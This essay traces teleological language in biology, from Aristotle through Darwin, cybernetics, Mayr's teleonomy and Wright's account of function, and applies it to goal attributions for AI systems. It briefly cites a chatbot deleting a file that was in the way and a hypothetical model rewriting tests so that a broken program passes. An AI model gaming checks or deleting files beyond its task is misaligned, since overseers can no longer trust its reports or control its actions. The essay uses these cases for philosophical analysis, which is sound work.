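# Teleological language in biology as a precedent for attributing goals to AI systems

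## Purpose in nature before 1940, and why AI raises the question again

Teleology is the explanation of a thing by an end that it serves. For example, a physiologist might write in a textbook that the heart is for pumping blood. A biologist might write in a popular book on evolution that a selfish gene is out to get copies of itself into the next generation. An engineer might write in notes on an AI system that the chatbot deleted a file that was in the way because it wanted to finish the task.

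Philosophers and biologists have argued since antiquity over whether teleological sentences about living things are true. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Okasha (2022) describes three ways to interpret the sentences that mention goals. They may state objective facts, they may come from anthropomorphism (the habit of seeing human traits where there are none), or they may be literally false but still help biologists think. Anyone who writes about AI systems whose behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by a programmer now faces the same choice.

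### Four readings of a goal attribution

A goal attribution is any statement that a system has a goal, wants something or is trying to do something. People who disagree about a goal attribution often mean different things by it, so it helps to distinguish four claims.

A function is what a part or trait is for. The heart's function is to pump blood. Noses hold up spectacles, but that is a lucky accident, not their function. A part can also fail to perform its function, which is why doctors can call a heart defective.

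A goal is an end state towards which the behaviour of a whole system tends. A salmon swimming upstream, for example, has the goal of reaching the stream where it hatched. Okasha points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything. Even a single behaviour can have a goal that differs from its function. Some freshwater plankton rise and sink in the water each day. The philosopher Larry Wright argued in 1973 that the goal of this movement is constant light, which an experimenter can show with artificial lamps, while its function is to keep the oxygen supply steady. Okasha thinks Wright got the biology slightly wrong, and that the benefit is more likely something such as avoiding predators. On either account, the plankton respond to light but benefit from something else that usually goes with it.

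A further claim is that the system has an inner representation of the goal, something inside it that stands for the end state and helps to produce the behaviour. Researchers who study animal minds usually mean this when they ask whether a rat's behaviour is "goal-directed". A tadpole develops reliably into a frog, but the philosopher Ernest Nagel saw no useful sense in which its genetic material resembles a desire or a belief. A representation can be as ordinary as the destination coordinates that a navigation app stores and uses to work out each turning.

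In the strongest sense, having a goal means consciously and deliberately intending something. Hardly anyone thinks the navigation app does that, even though it represents a destination, so finding a representation of a goal in a system would not show that the system consciously intends anything.

On these distinctions, the sentence about the heart only attributes a function to it. A gene has no brain, so the two stronger readings are false of it, and the dispute is about the remaining readings. The chatbot is a harder case because none of the four readings is obviously absurd. It is a whole system that acts in steps, has internal states that might represent things, and produces fluent sentences about its own intentions.

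### From Plato's craftsman to the vitalists

Two ancient accounts of where purpose comes from have lasted. In Plato's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus* (2005), a divine craftsman copies an eternal model and imposes mathematical order on an existing chaos, so that the universe and its parts produce good effects. Living things therefore get their purpose from a mind outside them.

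According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), Aristotle held that an organism develops from a principle of change within it, and that the end of that development also belongs to the organism. He rejected a rival idea, which he linked to Empedocles, that front teeth might come up sharp and back teeth flat by mere necessity, and that creatures whose parts happened to suit them survived while the rest perished. He argued that teeth come up that way always or nearly always, which is too regular for coincidence. He also accepted goals without conscious intent, holding that spiders spin webs and plants send roots downwards for the sake of something, though neither deliberates.

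The physician Galen carried this approach into anatomy, explaining each part by what it contributes to the activities of the whole animal. His anatomy dominated medicine until the seventeenth century, when natural philosophers began to explain bodies as machines. Hobbes and Descartes saw William Harvey's work on the circulation of the blood as a break with "final causes", Aristotle's term for the ends for which things exist. Robert Boyle saw it as evidence that mechanical and teleological explanations are compatible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that recent scholars find a good deal of Aristotle's thought in Harvey's work.

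Plato's idea of an outside designer meanwhile flourished in natural theology. In *Natural Theology* (1802), Paley argued that a stone needs no special explanation, but anyone who inspects a watch sees that its parts were put together for a purpose and infers that "the watch must have had a maker". He concluded that living things also had a maker, God.

Twelve years before Paley's book, Immanuel Kant questioned that step in *Critique of Judgment*. He argued that human beings, given the minds they have, cannot make sense of organisms without thinking of them as intended. But he held that nobody could establish that only a cause with intentions could have produced them. We do not observe purposes in nature, he wrote, but "merely add this concept to nature's products in our thought". He thought the habit unavoidable, and called it absurd to hope for another Newton who would explain even a blade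 of grass by laws that no intention had ordered. Yet he also thought it presumptuous to declare that mechanism alone could never produce an organism. So for Kant, talk of purpose reflects the observer's needs and leaves open how the organism came about. A similar idea returns in the 1980s with Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance".

The vitalists of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries held that physical properties could not explain the goal-directed organisation of living things, and that an extra vital force had to be at work. Versions of this view lasted into the twentieth century, when the embryologist Hans Driesch spoke of "entelechy" and the philosopher Henri Bergson spoke of an "élan vital". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr later dismissed both, objecting that naming an unknown factor only replaces one unknown with another (passage transcribed in Junger, 1993, *A Selection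 of Passages from Ernst Mayr*).

### Whether Darwin ended teleology or restored it

Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) explained apparent design without appealing to a craftsman or a vital force. Organisms vary, offspring inherit some of the variations, and some of those help their bearers survive and reproduce. Over many generations the helpful variations spread and accumulate, producing organisms that look designed for a purpose without anyone having intended it.

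Many of Darwin's readers thought he had put an end to teleology, but the American botanist Asa Gray thought the reverse. In *Nature* in June 1874, Gray praised Darwin for "bringing back" teleology to natural science and joining it to morphology, the study of form. Darwin replied to Gray on 5 June, "What you say about teleology pleases me especially", and added that he did not think anyone had noticed the point before. According to the editors of Darwin's correspondence, Gray himself had made the point in 1862, and Darwin had evidently forgotten.

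Darwin's contemporaries disagreed about whether he had promoted or undermined teleology, and about whether he deserved praise or blame for it. Lennox (1993), in *Darwin was a Teleologist*, reproduces a chart by the historian John Beatty that sorts them on both questions. Gray and Albert von Kölliker thought Darwin had promoted teleology, for which Gray praised him and Kölliker blamed him. Hermann von Helmholtz praised him for undermining it, while Karl Ernst von Baer blamed him for that. Thomas Huxley is hard to place on the chart because he wrote both that Darwin had dealt a deathblow to teleology as commonly understood and that a "wider teleology" rests on the theory of evolution.

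Lennox's own case rests on how Darwin reasoned in his botany. Primroses and cowslips come in two forms, in about equal numbers, one with a long style (the stalk in the female part of the flower) and one with a short style. Darwin crossed them in controlled experiments and found that pollen from either form works less well on flowers of its own form than on the other. The arrangement therefore favours crosses between distinct individuals, and such crosses give more fertile and more vigorous offspring. Selection would thus favour plants with the difference. Darwin concluded that the two forms exist because they promote intercrossing, and he called this their final cause. Stated generally, Lennox's schema runs as follows:

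1. A variation V is present in a population.
2. V has an effect E.
3. E is an advantage to the organisms that have V.
4. Selection would therefore favour V.
5. So V is there because of E.

The effects that earlier flowers had on their bearers' reproduction explain today's flowers. This explanation doesn't require causes to come after their effects. From 1973 onward, philosophers built accounts of function on much the same pattern.

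Darwin was also careful not to take the comparison with a designer too far. In some orchids, ancestral changes had turned the flower so that its lip no longer pointed upwards. In *Malaxis paludosa* the lip is back at the top because the ovary twists twice as far as usual, making a full turn. A designer would have undone the original twist, but selection can only work with the variations that occur.

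The biologist and philosopher Michael Ghiselin rejected this view. In *Darwin's language may seem teleological, but his thinking is another matter* (1994), he argued that Darwin's teleological expressions were metaphors and had no bearing on what Darwin meant. Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, similarly argued that Darwin gave up teleology soon after adopting natural selection and was sometimes careless in his language in later years. Carelessness seems a weaker defence than metaphor, because Darwin wrote in an early notebook, "is it anomaly in me to talk of Final Causes: consider this!", and went on using the term in published research. The remaining disagreement looks largely verbal. Ghiselin and Lennox agree that Darwin appealed to no designer and no vital force, but they differ over whether an explanation by advantageous consequences should be called teleological. Darwin's account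 of the primrose is teleological if the word means explaining a thing by what it is for.

Talk of final causes nevertheless declined, and David Haig notes that it went from commonplace at the start of the nineteenth century to rare by its end. A cruder kind of teleology, orthogenesis, outlived it. This theory, that an inner drive pushes evolution along set lines, stayed popular in Germany, France, the United States and Russia. It collapsed only around the 1940s, when, as Mayr recounts, George Gaylord Simpson and others showed that the fossils did not form the neat series the theory required and that no genetic mechanism could drive them. Biologists of that generation therefore had good reason to be wary of the word "purpose".

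### Mayr's objections, and a fifth

Mayr collected the objections behind that nervousness in order to answer them. They are usually summarized, with small changes to his wording and order, as four charges against teleological notions: they bring in a special life-force, require backward causation, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute mind where there is none.

He granted that the charge of invoking a life force, which he stated more broadly as a complaint about untestable metaphysical doctrine, had been fair against the vitalists. It did not apply to a Darwinian who asks what a trait is for.

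The more interesting worry is that explaining behaviour by its purpose implies backward causation. A turtle swims to the shore in order to lay her eggs, but the laying comes after the swimming and so cannot cause it. If a shark eats the turtle on the way, the laying never happens. Mayr replied that a program already in the animal starts and guides the behaviour. His reply was part of the mid-century discussion of feedback and "teleonomy", a word biologists adopted to describe goal-directedness without suggesting that the future acts on the present.

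As for mechanism, Mayr answered in the passages Junger copied out that an explanation specific to organisms need not break any law of physics or chemistry. He added that nothing in the inanimate world, except man-made machines, corresponds to goal-directed activity.

The remaining issue is the attribution of mind. In his 1992 article, Mayr said that he avoided the words "purpose" and "intention" when explaining goal-directed processes in animals and plants, and treated "goal-directed" as plain description. He had been less strict in an essay in his 1988 book *Toward a New Philosophy of Biology*, which Junger excerpted, where he wrote that migrating birds "act purposefully" because of their programming.

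Allen and Bekoff (1994), in *Function, Natural Design, and Animal Behavior*, added a fifth complaint, that teleological claims can't be tested. They noted that the complaints overlap, since backward causation would itself conflict with mechanism. They thought vitalism no longer troubled most biologists but the other concerns still did. Caution about testing shows in how researchers write. One team titled its paper with a question about the function of encounters between ants, but never said outright what the function was. Some teleological claims have been tested, though. When a fox approaches, a brown hare stands up on its hind legs, perhaps to watch the fox, or to signal that it has seen the fox and that a chase is pointless. These hypotheses predict different behaviour, and observations in a study of hares supported the signalling hypothesis.

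### How training produces a language model

Chatbots run on language models. A language model is a very large calculation that takes in a stretch of text and gives a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The result depends on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often hundreds of billions of them. The weights start out random, and so do the predictions. In pretraining, a computer runs the model over an enormous body of writing and scores each prediction. If the text reads "the heart pumps blood" and the model gave "blood" a probability *p*, the usual penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and about 1.39 for 0.25. The training program uses calculus to find whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the penalty, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This procedure is called gradient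 descent. After a vast number of repetitions, the model predicts text well enough to continue an argument or write a working program.

After pretraining, a model can reliably do little besides continue text. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers, and after that apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer or carries out a task and receives a numerical reward. The reward may come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, or from another model trained to imitate human ratings. The training program then changes the weights to make behaviour that earned a high reward more likely. The quantity that training improves is called the training objective, which is prediction accuracy in pretraining and reward in reinforcement learning. Developers choose the objective and much of the data, but they do not write the weights, and they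 cannot simply inspect the weights to find out why the model does what it does.

Suppose an engineer asks such a model to repair a program that fails its tests, and the model rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. The engineer reports that the model "wanted" to pass the tests, or "tried" to cheat. This might be a claim about function, meaning that the model behaves this way because similar behaviour earned reward during training. That explanation has the same form as Darwin's explanation of the primrose. The claim that passing the tests is the model's goal needs more evidence, such as whether the model looks for another route when the engineer locks the test file. A claim about an inner representation concerns what happens inside the model as it works. There is no agreed way to find out whether the model has conscious intent, and its own testimony is poor evidence because pretraining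 fits the model to the writing of people, who often say "I wanted".

The old objections about life-forces and backward causation have little force here, since no one proposes a life-force in AI systems and training comes before the behavior it helps explain. The objection that goal language attributes mind where there is none still applies in full, as does the demand for a test. AI systems also differ from the primrose because their training involves some conscious design. Lennox describes natural selection as the teleology of the stock breeder with the conscious design removed, whereas developers choose what to reward, much as a breeder chooses which animals to mate. But a breeder who selects for one trait may get others along with it, and knowing what the developers wanted does not settle what, if anything, the model is trying to do.

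## 1943 to 1974: feedback, programs and the word "teleonomy"

In the 1940s, machine designers did most to make "purpose" a respectable scientific word. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device for anti-aircraft guns that would predict an aircraft's position from tracking data. A shell takes time to climb, so a gunner has to aim where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering identifies this work as the origin of a short paper that became central to the founding of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

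### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to study any object from the outside, by recording its inputs and outputs and ignoring how it is built. They counted its behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought the idea too useful to drop.

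Only some machines have a purpose in this sense. A clockmaker has a purpose in making a clock, but the clock's movement does not tend towards any final condition. Reaching a target is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works, but not part of how a gun works, since someone can fire a gun at random.

They then reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour under the control of negative feedback, in which the remaining error determines what the object does next. A household thermostat, though not one of their examples, shows the steps:

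1. Someone sets the dial to 20°C.
2. A sensor registers that the room is at 17°C.
3. The device compares the two figures and finds an error of 3 degrees.
4. The error switches the heater on.
5. The room warms, the error shrinks, and at 20°C the heater goes off.
6. Someone opens a window, the room cools, the error returns and the heater starts again.

The feedback is "negative" because the correction opposes the error. The dial setting and the present temperature start the heater, and both exist before the room gets warm, so nothing in the sequence runs backwards in time.

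Feedback can also increase an error. Suppose a device corrects itself in steps, and each correction is *k* times the current error *e*, so that the next error is (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 4 shrinks to 2, then 1, then 0.5. With *k* = 2.5, the same error becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5, because every correction overshoots by more than the error it started from. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. Such a patient looks normal at rest, but when he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The comparison with machines led them to suggest that the main job of the cerebellum is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

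They also graded purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to correct the movement. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to but shows no sign of anticipating where that will go. A cat runs towards where the mouse is about to be, which requires forecasting one path. A person who throws a stone at a moving target has to forecast two, the target's and the stone's.

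Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow held that one analysis of behaviour covers both machines and animals, however complex the behaviour is. They granted that the insides differ greatly, since organisms are largely protein and machines were largely metal. They had found no quality that one group has and the other lacks, but they left open the possibility of finding one later. They also set aside the question of final causes. On their definition, a system can be both teleological and fully deterministic.

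On this account the thermostat has a goal, but the paper claims no more than that. Its method leaves out the object's internal workings, so it cannot establish whether the object represents its goal, let alone consciously intends anything.

### The marble in the bowl

The cybernetic definition depends on feedback, which is one way of reaching a goal. Gerd Sommerhoff, in 1950, and later Ernest Nagel looked for a more general description that would cover people, organisms without intentions and inanimate systems. Nagel defended an account with two main conditions in a 1961 book and again in lectures in 1977. Behaviour must be plastic, meaning that the system can reach the goal by different routes or from different starting points. It must also be persistent, meaning that the system adjusts, within limits, when something threatens to push it off course.

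Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* illustrates both with Nagel's favourite example, the system that keeps mammalian blood at about 90 per cent water whatever the animal has been doing. The kidneys take water out of the blood faster when the animal drinks, and the muscles release more water into the blood when it sweats.

A marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent too. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there if someone flicks it away. Nagel was unwilling to say the marble has a goal, because almost anything that settles into equilibrium would then have one and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that faulty systems would have the wrong goals. A thermostat that holds the room at 25°C because its sensor is broken would count as aiming at 25°C.

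So Nagel adopted a third condition from Sommerhoff, orthogonality. The variables that govern the behaviour must be independent: within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. The marble fails this condition because its position, together with the laws of physics, fixes the force pulling it back. A steam engine with a Watt governor meets it. The governor has a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up, which reduces the supply of steam. If a mechanic disconnects the governor, any engine speed can go with any spread of the arms, because no law of nature ties the two together without the linkage.

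This sounds promising, but it is hard to say which variables have to be independent. Bedau goes through the options and finds a counterexample for each:

- If any two independent variables will do, then a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since the local temperature changes its length.
- If there must be two independent restoring forces, then a steel pendulum hanging over a magnet qualifies.
- If the restoring forces must also work in a coordinated way, then the kidneys and muscles fail, because each responds separately to the state of the blood.
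- If the disturbing forces must be independent of the restoring forces, then most real goal-directed systems fail, because balancing disturbances is exactly what they do.

Nagel's last version made an exception for any balance that the system itself brings about. Bedau replies that shattering the bowl destroys the marble's balance just as disconnecting the governor destroys the engine's, so the marble again qualifies as goal-directed. He concludes that no purely descriptive definition will work, and that a goal-directed system can't be defined without some reference to value. Nagel was sure in advance that the marble should not count, and each new condition was an attempt to fit that judgment. This is a reason to doubt that another condition would answer Bedau, though one could still look for a better one.

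### What Pittendrigh wanted from a new word

Many biologists wanted to study adaptation and say openly that organisms are directed at ends, but they worried about sounding like vitalists. Colin Pittendrigh, a biologist best known for his research on daily rhythms, suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" in a 1958 chapter on adaptation and behaviour. He wanted to stress that "the recognition and description of end-directedness" involves no belief that the end causes the behaviour.

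Pittendrigh thought that teleology's old association with Aristotle had done damage. Since biologists lacked a good explanation of adaptation well into the twentieth century, many came close to denying that it existed. Pittendrigh was unfair to Aristotle, though, who distinguished the end a thing serves from the cause that produces it. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, remarks that Aristotle's biology would count as teleonomic by Pittendrigh's definition.

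Hennig thinks the valuable part of the proposal is that it separates description from explanation. Two biologists can agree that a turtle is heading for the beach to lay her eggs while disagreeing about what makes her do it. If one explanation fails, they still know what they were trying to explain and can look for another.

Pittendrigh claimed in a letter to have invented the word, not realizing that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 for much the same purpose. Allport disliked explaining people's conduct by inner traits such as aggressiveness. He proposed instead to describe a person "teleonomically", by the purposes the person seems to be trying to carry out, without claiming that a force or a conscious aim lay behind them. Hennig considers Allport's version better worked out than Pittendrigh's, but biologists did not take it up.

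### Williams, Monod and Mayr's program

Within about fifteen years, three prominent biologists had given the word three further meanings. George C. Williams, in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), used "teleonomy" for a branch of research, the study of adaptation, whose central question about any trait is what function it has. Jacques Monod, in *Chance and Necessity*, published in French in 1970, used it for a property of all living things. He wrote that they are objects with a project, which is to pass on to the next generation the information characteristic of their species. Any structure or activity that helps with this is teleonomic, even a part of the body that doesn't move. Mayr's complaint that Monod's teleonomy was just adaptation under another name is fair, but it largely applies to Pittendrigh's as well.

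Mayr adopted the word "teleonomy" in 1961 and narrowed its meaning. He asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had set off south on the night of 25 August. A proximate explanation describes how the behaviour comes about in the individual, in this case because the days had shortened and a cold air mass had passed over. An ultimate explanation gives the reason evolution favoured the behaviour. A bird that eats insects would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so selection has given warblers a constitution that responds to the right cues. For Mayr, a genetic program connects the two explanations, since natural selection shapes the program over many generations and the program then directs the bird. He held that evolution as a whole has no purpose because it follows no program.

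In 1974 Mayr made the program part of the definition of teleonomy. He wrote that a teleonomic process or behaviour is one that "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". For Mayr, a program is coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it towards an end. He regarded the program as material and used it to answer the charge of backward causation. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, notes that Mayr declared the problem of teleology entirely solved in the same essay.

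A closed program is a complete set of instructions in the DNA, and Mayr thought most instinctive behaviour in insects was of this kind. A young cowbird also follows a closed program. It grows up in the nest of another species but seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, though it has never seen one. An open program leaves something for experience to fill in. A newly hatched goose inherits a tendency to follow, but experience supplies the object, so it treats the first moving thing it meets as a parent. Mayr later added "somatic" programs, which development builds in the body. When a turkey cock displays to a hen, for example, his nervous system rather than his DNA directs the movements.

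Mayr coined the word "teleomatic" to separate teleonomic processes from those that reach an end point only because of natural laws and outside conditions, such as hot iron cooling, a stone falling to the ground, or a river running to the sea. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels objected that we can predict the stone's fall, so we might as well say that the stone has a program for falling. Mayr answered that predictability is not what makes something a program, and that by Engels's reasoning a stone that happens to kill someone in the mountains had a program to kill.

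Okasha points out that Mayr put deliberate action in a further class, "purposive behaviour", in which an animal has a mental representation of its goal and acts to attain it. Mayr thought this was common in mammals and birds. A bacterium's swimming towards oxygen is therefore teleonomic but not purposive, although both kinds of behaviour are goal-directed.

Pittendrigh and Mayr both said they owed a great deal to cybernetics, but Nahas argues that neither kept its most distinctive features. Mayr clearly differed from Rosenblueth and his colleagues, who looked only at behaviour and considered feedback essential. He located the goal inside the organism and thought that the mechanism that starts the behaviour is what matters, while feedback merely improves precision.

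Mayr's view of machines was less steady. In 1961 he counted a programmed computer among the individuals that can act purposefully, and in 1974 he extended "teleonomic" to artefacts, even loaded dice. By 1992 he held that artefacts are only analogues of teleonomic systems. Yet in the same article he wrote that biological programs and those of information theory are strictly equivalent, and that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition. If so, it is hard to see why a computer that runs a program towards some end should be only an analogue.

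Hennig objects instead that Mayr undid what Pittendrigh had set out to do. If teleonomic processes are by definition those that run on a program, nobody can discover that they run on something else. A biologist who gave up the idea of a program would also have to stop calling these processes teleonomic. This matters because few biologists would now describe the genome as Mayr did.

### Reflexes, a dry stream and rival goals

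Nagel argued against Mayr that control by a program does not make a process goal-directed, because the knee jerk is controlled by a program but lacks persistence (Suppes, 2012, *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited*). He also doubted that anyone could apply the distinction between open and closed programs in practice. Mayr replied that some reflexes are plainly teleonomic, such as the one that shuts the eyelid when something comes at the eye. He suggested that the knee jerk may be an irrelevant property of certain nerves, as heart sounds are irrelevant to the working of the heart. This is reasonable for the knee jerk, but it classifies reflexes mainly by whether they are useful rather than by whether a program controls them.

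Suppose a salmon is swimming back to the stream where it hatched, but the stream has dried up. Most people would say the salmon still has the goal of reaching the stream, yet there is no stream to send the "signals from the goal" that the 1943 definition requires. Nor can we define the goal as the state the fish in fact reaches, since it will not get there. Okasha thinks this case defeats any attempt to define goal-directedness by feedback alone. An account that looks inside the fish avoids the problem, because whatever guides the salmon was there before it set out.

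The most general problem is that a system's behaviour does not determine which goal it has. The thermostat keeps the room at 20°C, but it also keeps the sensor at 20°C. If someone holds a candle under the sensor, the heater stays off while the room gets cold, which suggests that the sensor's temperature better describes the goal. But the device also keeps an internal electrical signal at a certain level, and the candle test does not show which of the two is the goal. Further experiments would narrow down the possibilities. Okasha accepts that considering what a system would do in other conditions may help, but he thinks it is better to look directly at internal factors than to define goals by behaviour.

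Deliberate human action is also a difficult case. Nearly everyone who wrote on the subject agreed that it is goal-directed, but much of it is neither plastic nor persistent. We start things, fail, change our minds and do something else. Okasha suspects that theorists included human action because a conscious representation of a goal lies behind it, and that its outward resemblance to the regulation of body temperature mattered little.

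All this favours Mayr's strategy of looking inside, but not his idea of a program. Nagel's main objection was that nobody can observe the program, so our judgments about goals must have some other basis. Okasha replies that how we find out whether a process is goal-directed is a separate question from what makes it so. That seems right in principle, but Mayr conceded that biologists infer the program from the behaviour it is supposed to explain, which leaves no independent check on whether it exists. Genetics has since weakened the idea further, and Okasha calls the program a metaphor at best. Genes matter in all these processes, but their activity often depends on triggers in the environment, and the genome reacts to its surroundings more than it directs the processes.

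### A natural kind, or something we project

Mayr and Nagel both tested their definitions against a list of clear cases, which assumes that goal-directed processes form a natural kind. A natural kind, such as gold, is a class whose members belong together because of what they are like, regardless of what anyone thinks of them. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt that goal-directed processes form one. First, biologists seldom use the term "goal-directed" in their ordinary work, although neuroscientists and psychologists do. Second, the processes on the list are very different from one another. Knowing how a tadpole turns into a frog does not help explain how a salamander regrows a leg or how a salmon finds its stream. Third, experiments in psychology suggest that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none.

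He sees one good way to defend the idea that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, which is to find a mechanism they share. He thinks the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps produce the process. The system compares its actual condition with the represented goal and changes that condition to match. Some animal behaviour works this way. The representation can be conscious or unconscious, so this account explains why human action belongs on the list, which Mayr's could not easily do. But to cover a tadpole's development, some state of its genes would have to represent the adult frog, and the claim that genes represent bodies is much more controversial than the claim that brains represent the world.

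If no such mechanism turns up, or if it picks out the wrong processes, Okasha thinks we should give up the idea that goal-directed processes form a natural kind. His alternative explanation is that we project goals onto nature. A firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and an immune system's production of T cells may have nothing in common except that each looks to us like the work of something consciously aiming at a result, or like the product of a designer who was.

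In 1961 Nagel was less sure of the boundary between systems with goals and systems without them than he was later. In a passage that Suppes quotes, he observed that physicists before Newton thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and that scientists reclassified such things once they understood the physics better. He called it an open question whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

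Bedau raises a standard objection to views of this type. He considers the proposal that a plastic and persistent system is goal-directed only if people take a suitable interest in its end state. He answers that there are surely undiscovered organisms with goals that interest nobody, and that caring about a marble does not give it a goal. This answer is effective against that proposal but weaker against Okasha's, which is about why we group certain processes together. A projectivist could say that undiscovered organisms belong in the group because they would strike us in the same way. The psychological evidence is not decisive either, since some purposes could be real even if people tend to see too many. Okasha concludes that goal-directedness may be objective, but that only a common inner mechanism would show it.

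### Why the word faded, and whether to revive it

In 1987 the behavioural scientist Nicholas Thompson observed that "teleonomy" had not caught on, and it is still uncommon. This is partly because the word had too many meanings. By the mid-1970s it could refer to an organised system, a field of research, the reproduction of the species or the running of a program.

The word "teleonomy" had also been useful mainly as a way for writers to show colleagues that they believed in adaptation but not in vital forces. This mattered in 1958, when people still remembered the vitalists Driesch and Bergson, but became unnecessary once vitalism was dead and adaptation was respectable. Biologists then began to argue about how common adaptation is, and a definition that counted every organised living thing as adapted hindered that argument.

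From the 1970s on, Larry Wright and other philosophers argued that explanations like Darwin's account of the primrose are both teleological and perfectly causal. If they are right, biologists don't need to apologize for asking what a trait is for, and the word "teleonomy", which was designed to avoid that apology, is redundant. In the same period, cybernetics was in decline, and philosophers who wanted to analyse the terms that biologists actually use found "function" everywhere and "goal" much less often. Most of them therefore turned from goals to functions, leaving the dispute about goal-directedness unsettled.

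On a deflationary view, "teleonomy" was a synonym for goal-directedness whose scope was disputed, and it was mostly harmless and probably unnecessary. "Teleology" can mean either the appearance of purpose or explanation by purpose, and a separate word might help to distinguish them, though context nearly always shows which one a writer means. A new name for goal-directedness doesn't solve the harder problem of saying what goals are and which systems have them.

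Hennig would restrict "teleonomy" to descriptions of an activity by ends already present in it. A woman swinging an axe may be chopping wood and making firewood, and anyone watching can describe her action either way. She may also intend to light a fire later, which can explain what she is doing but doesn't describe it, because she is not lighting one yet. The distinction is useful and close to what Allport and Pittendrigh wanted, though one can draw it without the word.

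Others want a more ambitious revival. Peter Corning, who organised a Linnean Society conference on teleonomy with Dick Vane-Wright, uses the word for an internal purposiveness, produced by natural selection, that organisms show in their development and daily activities. He argues that biologists have underrated its influence on evolution. What animals do affects which of them survive, so he counts proximate causes among the causes of selection. Mayr's distinction between proximate and ultimate causes, by contrast, seems to make goal-directed behaviour only a product of selection.

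Probably no Darwinian ever denied this. Mayr distinguished two kinds of answer to the question of why the warbler flies south, and his distinction is consistent with the flight affecting the warbler's chances of survival. Kevin Laland and colleagues made a stronger case in 2011. They pointed out that organisms alter their surroundings, for instance by building nests and dams, and that these changes then affect the selection that acts on later generations, sometimes after a long delay. Simpler models that attribute the whole outcome to selection may leave some of this out. How much they leave out is an empirical question that biologists already study under the name of niche construction.

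## 1973 onward: explaining function by past selection

Saying that the function of the heart is to pump blood seems to explain why animals have hearts, but philosophers in the 1950s and 1960s found it hard to say how. Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel both treated explaining a fact as deducing it from laws and other facts, and Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, described the problem this caused. If a vertebrate is alive, and its blood has to circulate for it to stay alive, it doesn't follow that the animal has a heart, because an artificial pump could circulate the blood. Adding the premise that only a heart can circulate blood makes the deduction valid, but the premise is false. Restricting such premises to normal circumstances doesn't help either, because the function of a person's left kidney is to clear waste from the blood, yet in normal circumstances the right kidney could do this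 alone.

Larry Wright gave up on the deduction in a 1973 paper called "Functions". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his formula, the function of X is Z when:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Hearts are there because they pump blood, and the pumping results from their being there. Condition 2 rules out cases such as oxygen. Oxygen is in the blood because it combines with haemoglobin, but the combining is how it gets there, not a result of its being there, so Wright could deny that combining with haemoglobin is oxygen's function.

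Wright's formula doesn't make an effect produce its own cause, though it sounds as if it does. X and Z are kinds of thing, and the instances that explain are earlier than the ones we want to explain. Your heart formed partly because your ancestors' hearts pumped blood, which kept them alive long enough to pass on the genes for building hearts. Mayr had avoided backward causation by positing a program inside the animal, whereas Wright's formula appeals to the animal's ancestors, whose existence nobody disputes.

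### The leaking hose

Wright wanted one formula for both organs and artefacts, so he left open what sort of process the "because" refers to. In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse showed that the formula therefore assigns functions to things that have none. In one of his examples, a scientist builds a laser and connects it by a rubber hose to a supply of chlorine gas. After switching it on he notices a leak in the hose, but before he can mend it he breathes in the gas and passes out. The leak is still there because it releases gas, since otherwise he would have mended it, and the release of gas is a consequence of the leak. By Wright's formula, then, the leak has the function of releasing gas, which is absurd. Boorse also described a man whose obesity persists because it keeps him from exercising, though preventing exercise is not its function.

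Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoided such cases by specifying what kind of history gives a thing a function. For Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), the proper function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Millikan's definition, first given in a 1984 book and defended in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), is more general. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things and something those earlier things did helps explain why they kept being copied. The leak has no proper function under either definition, because it is not a copy of earlier leaks and gassing a scientist has never caused leaks to multiply.

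Philosophers call these accounts etiological because they define function by causal history. This report uses the term selected-effect function for a function defined this way. Buller (1998), in *Etiological Theories of Function*, distinguished two theories that had seemed to be different wordings of one. On the strong version, an effect is a trait's function only if selection favoured the trait over some alternative because of that effect. The weak version requires only that the trait is hereditary and that the effect helped the animal's ancestors to survive and breed. A useful hereditary trait that never had a rival therefore has a function only on the weak version.

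### Pumping and thumping

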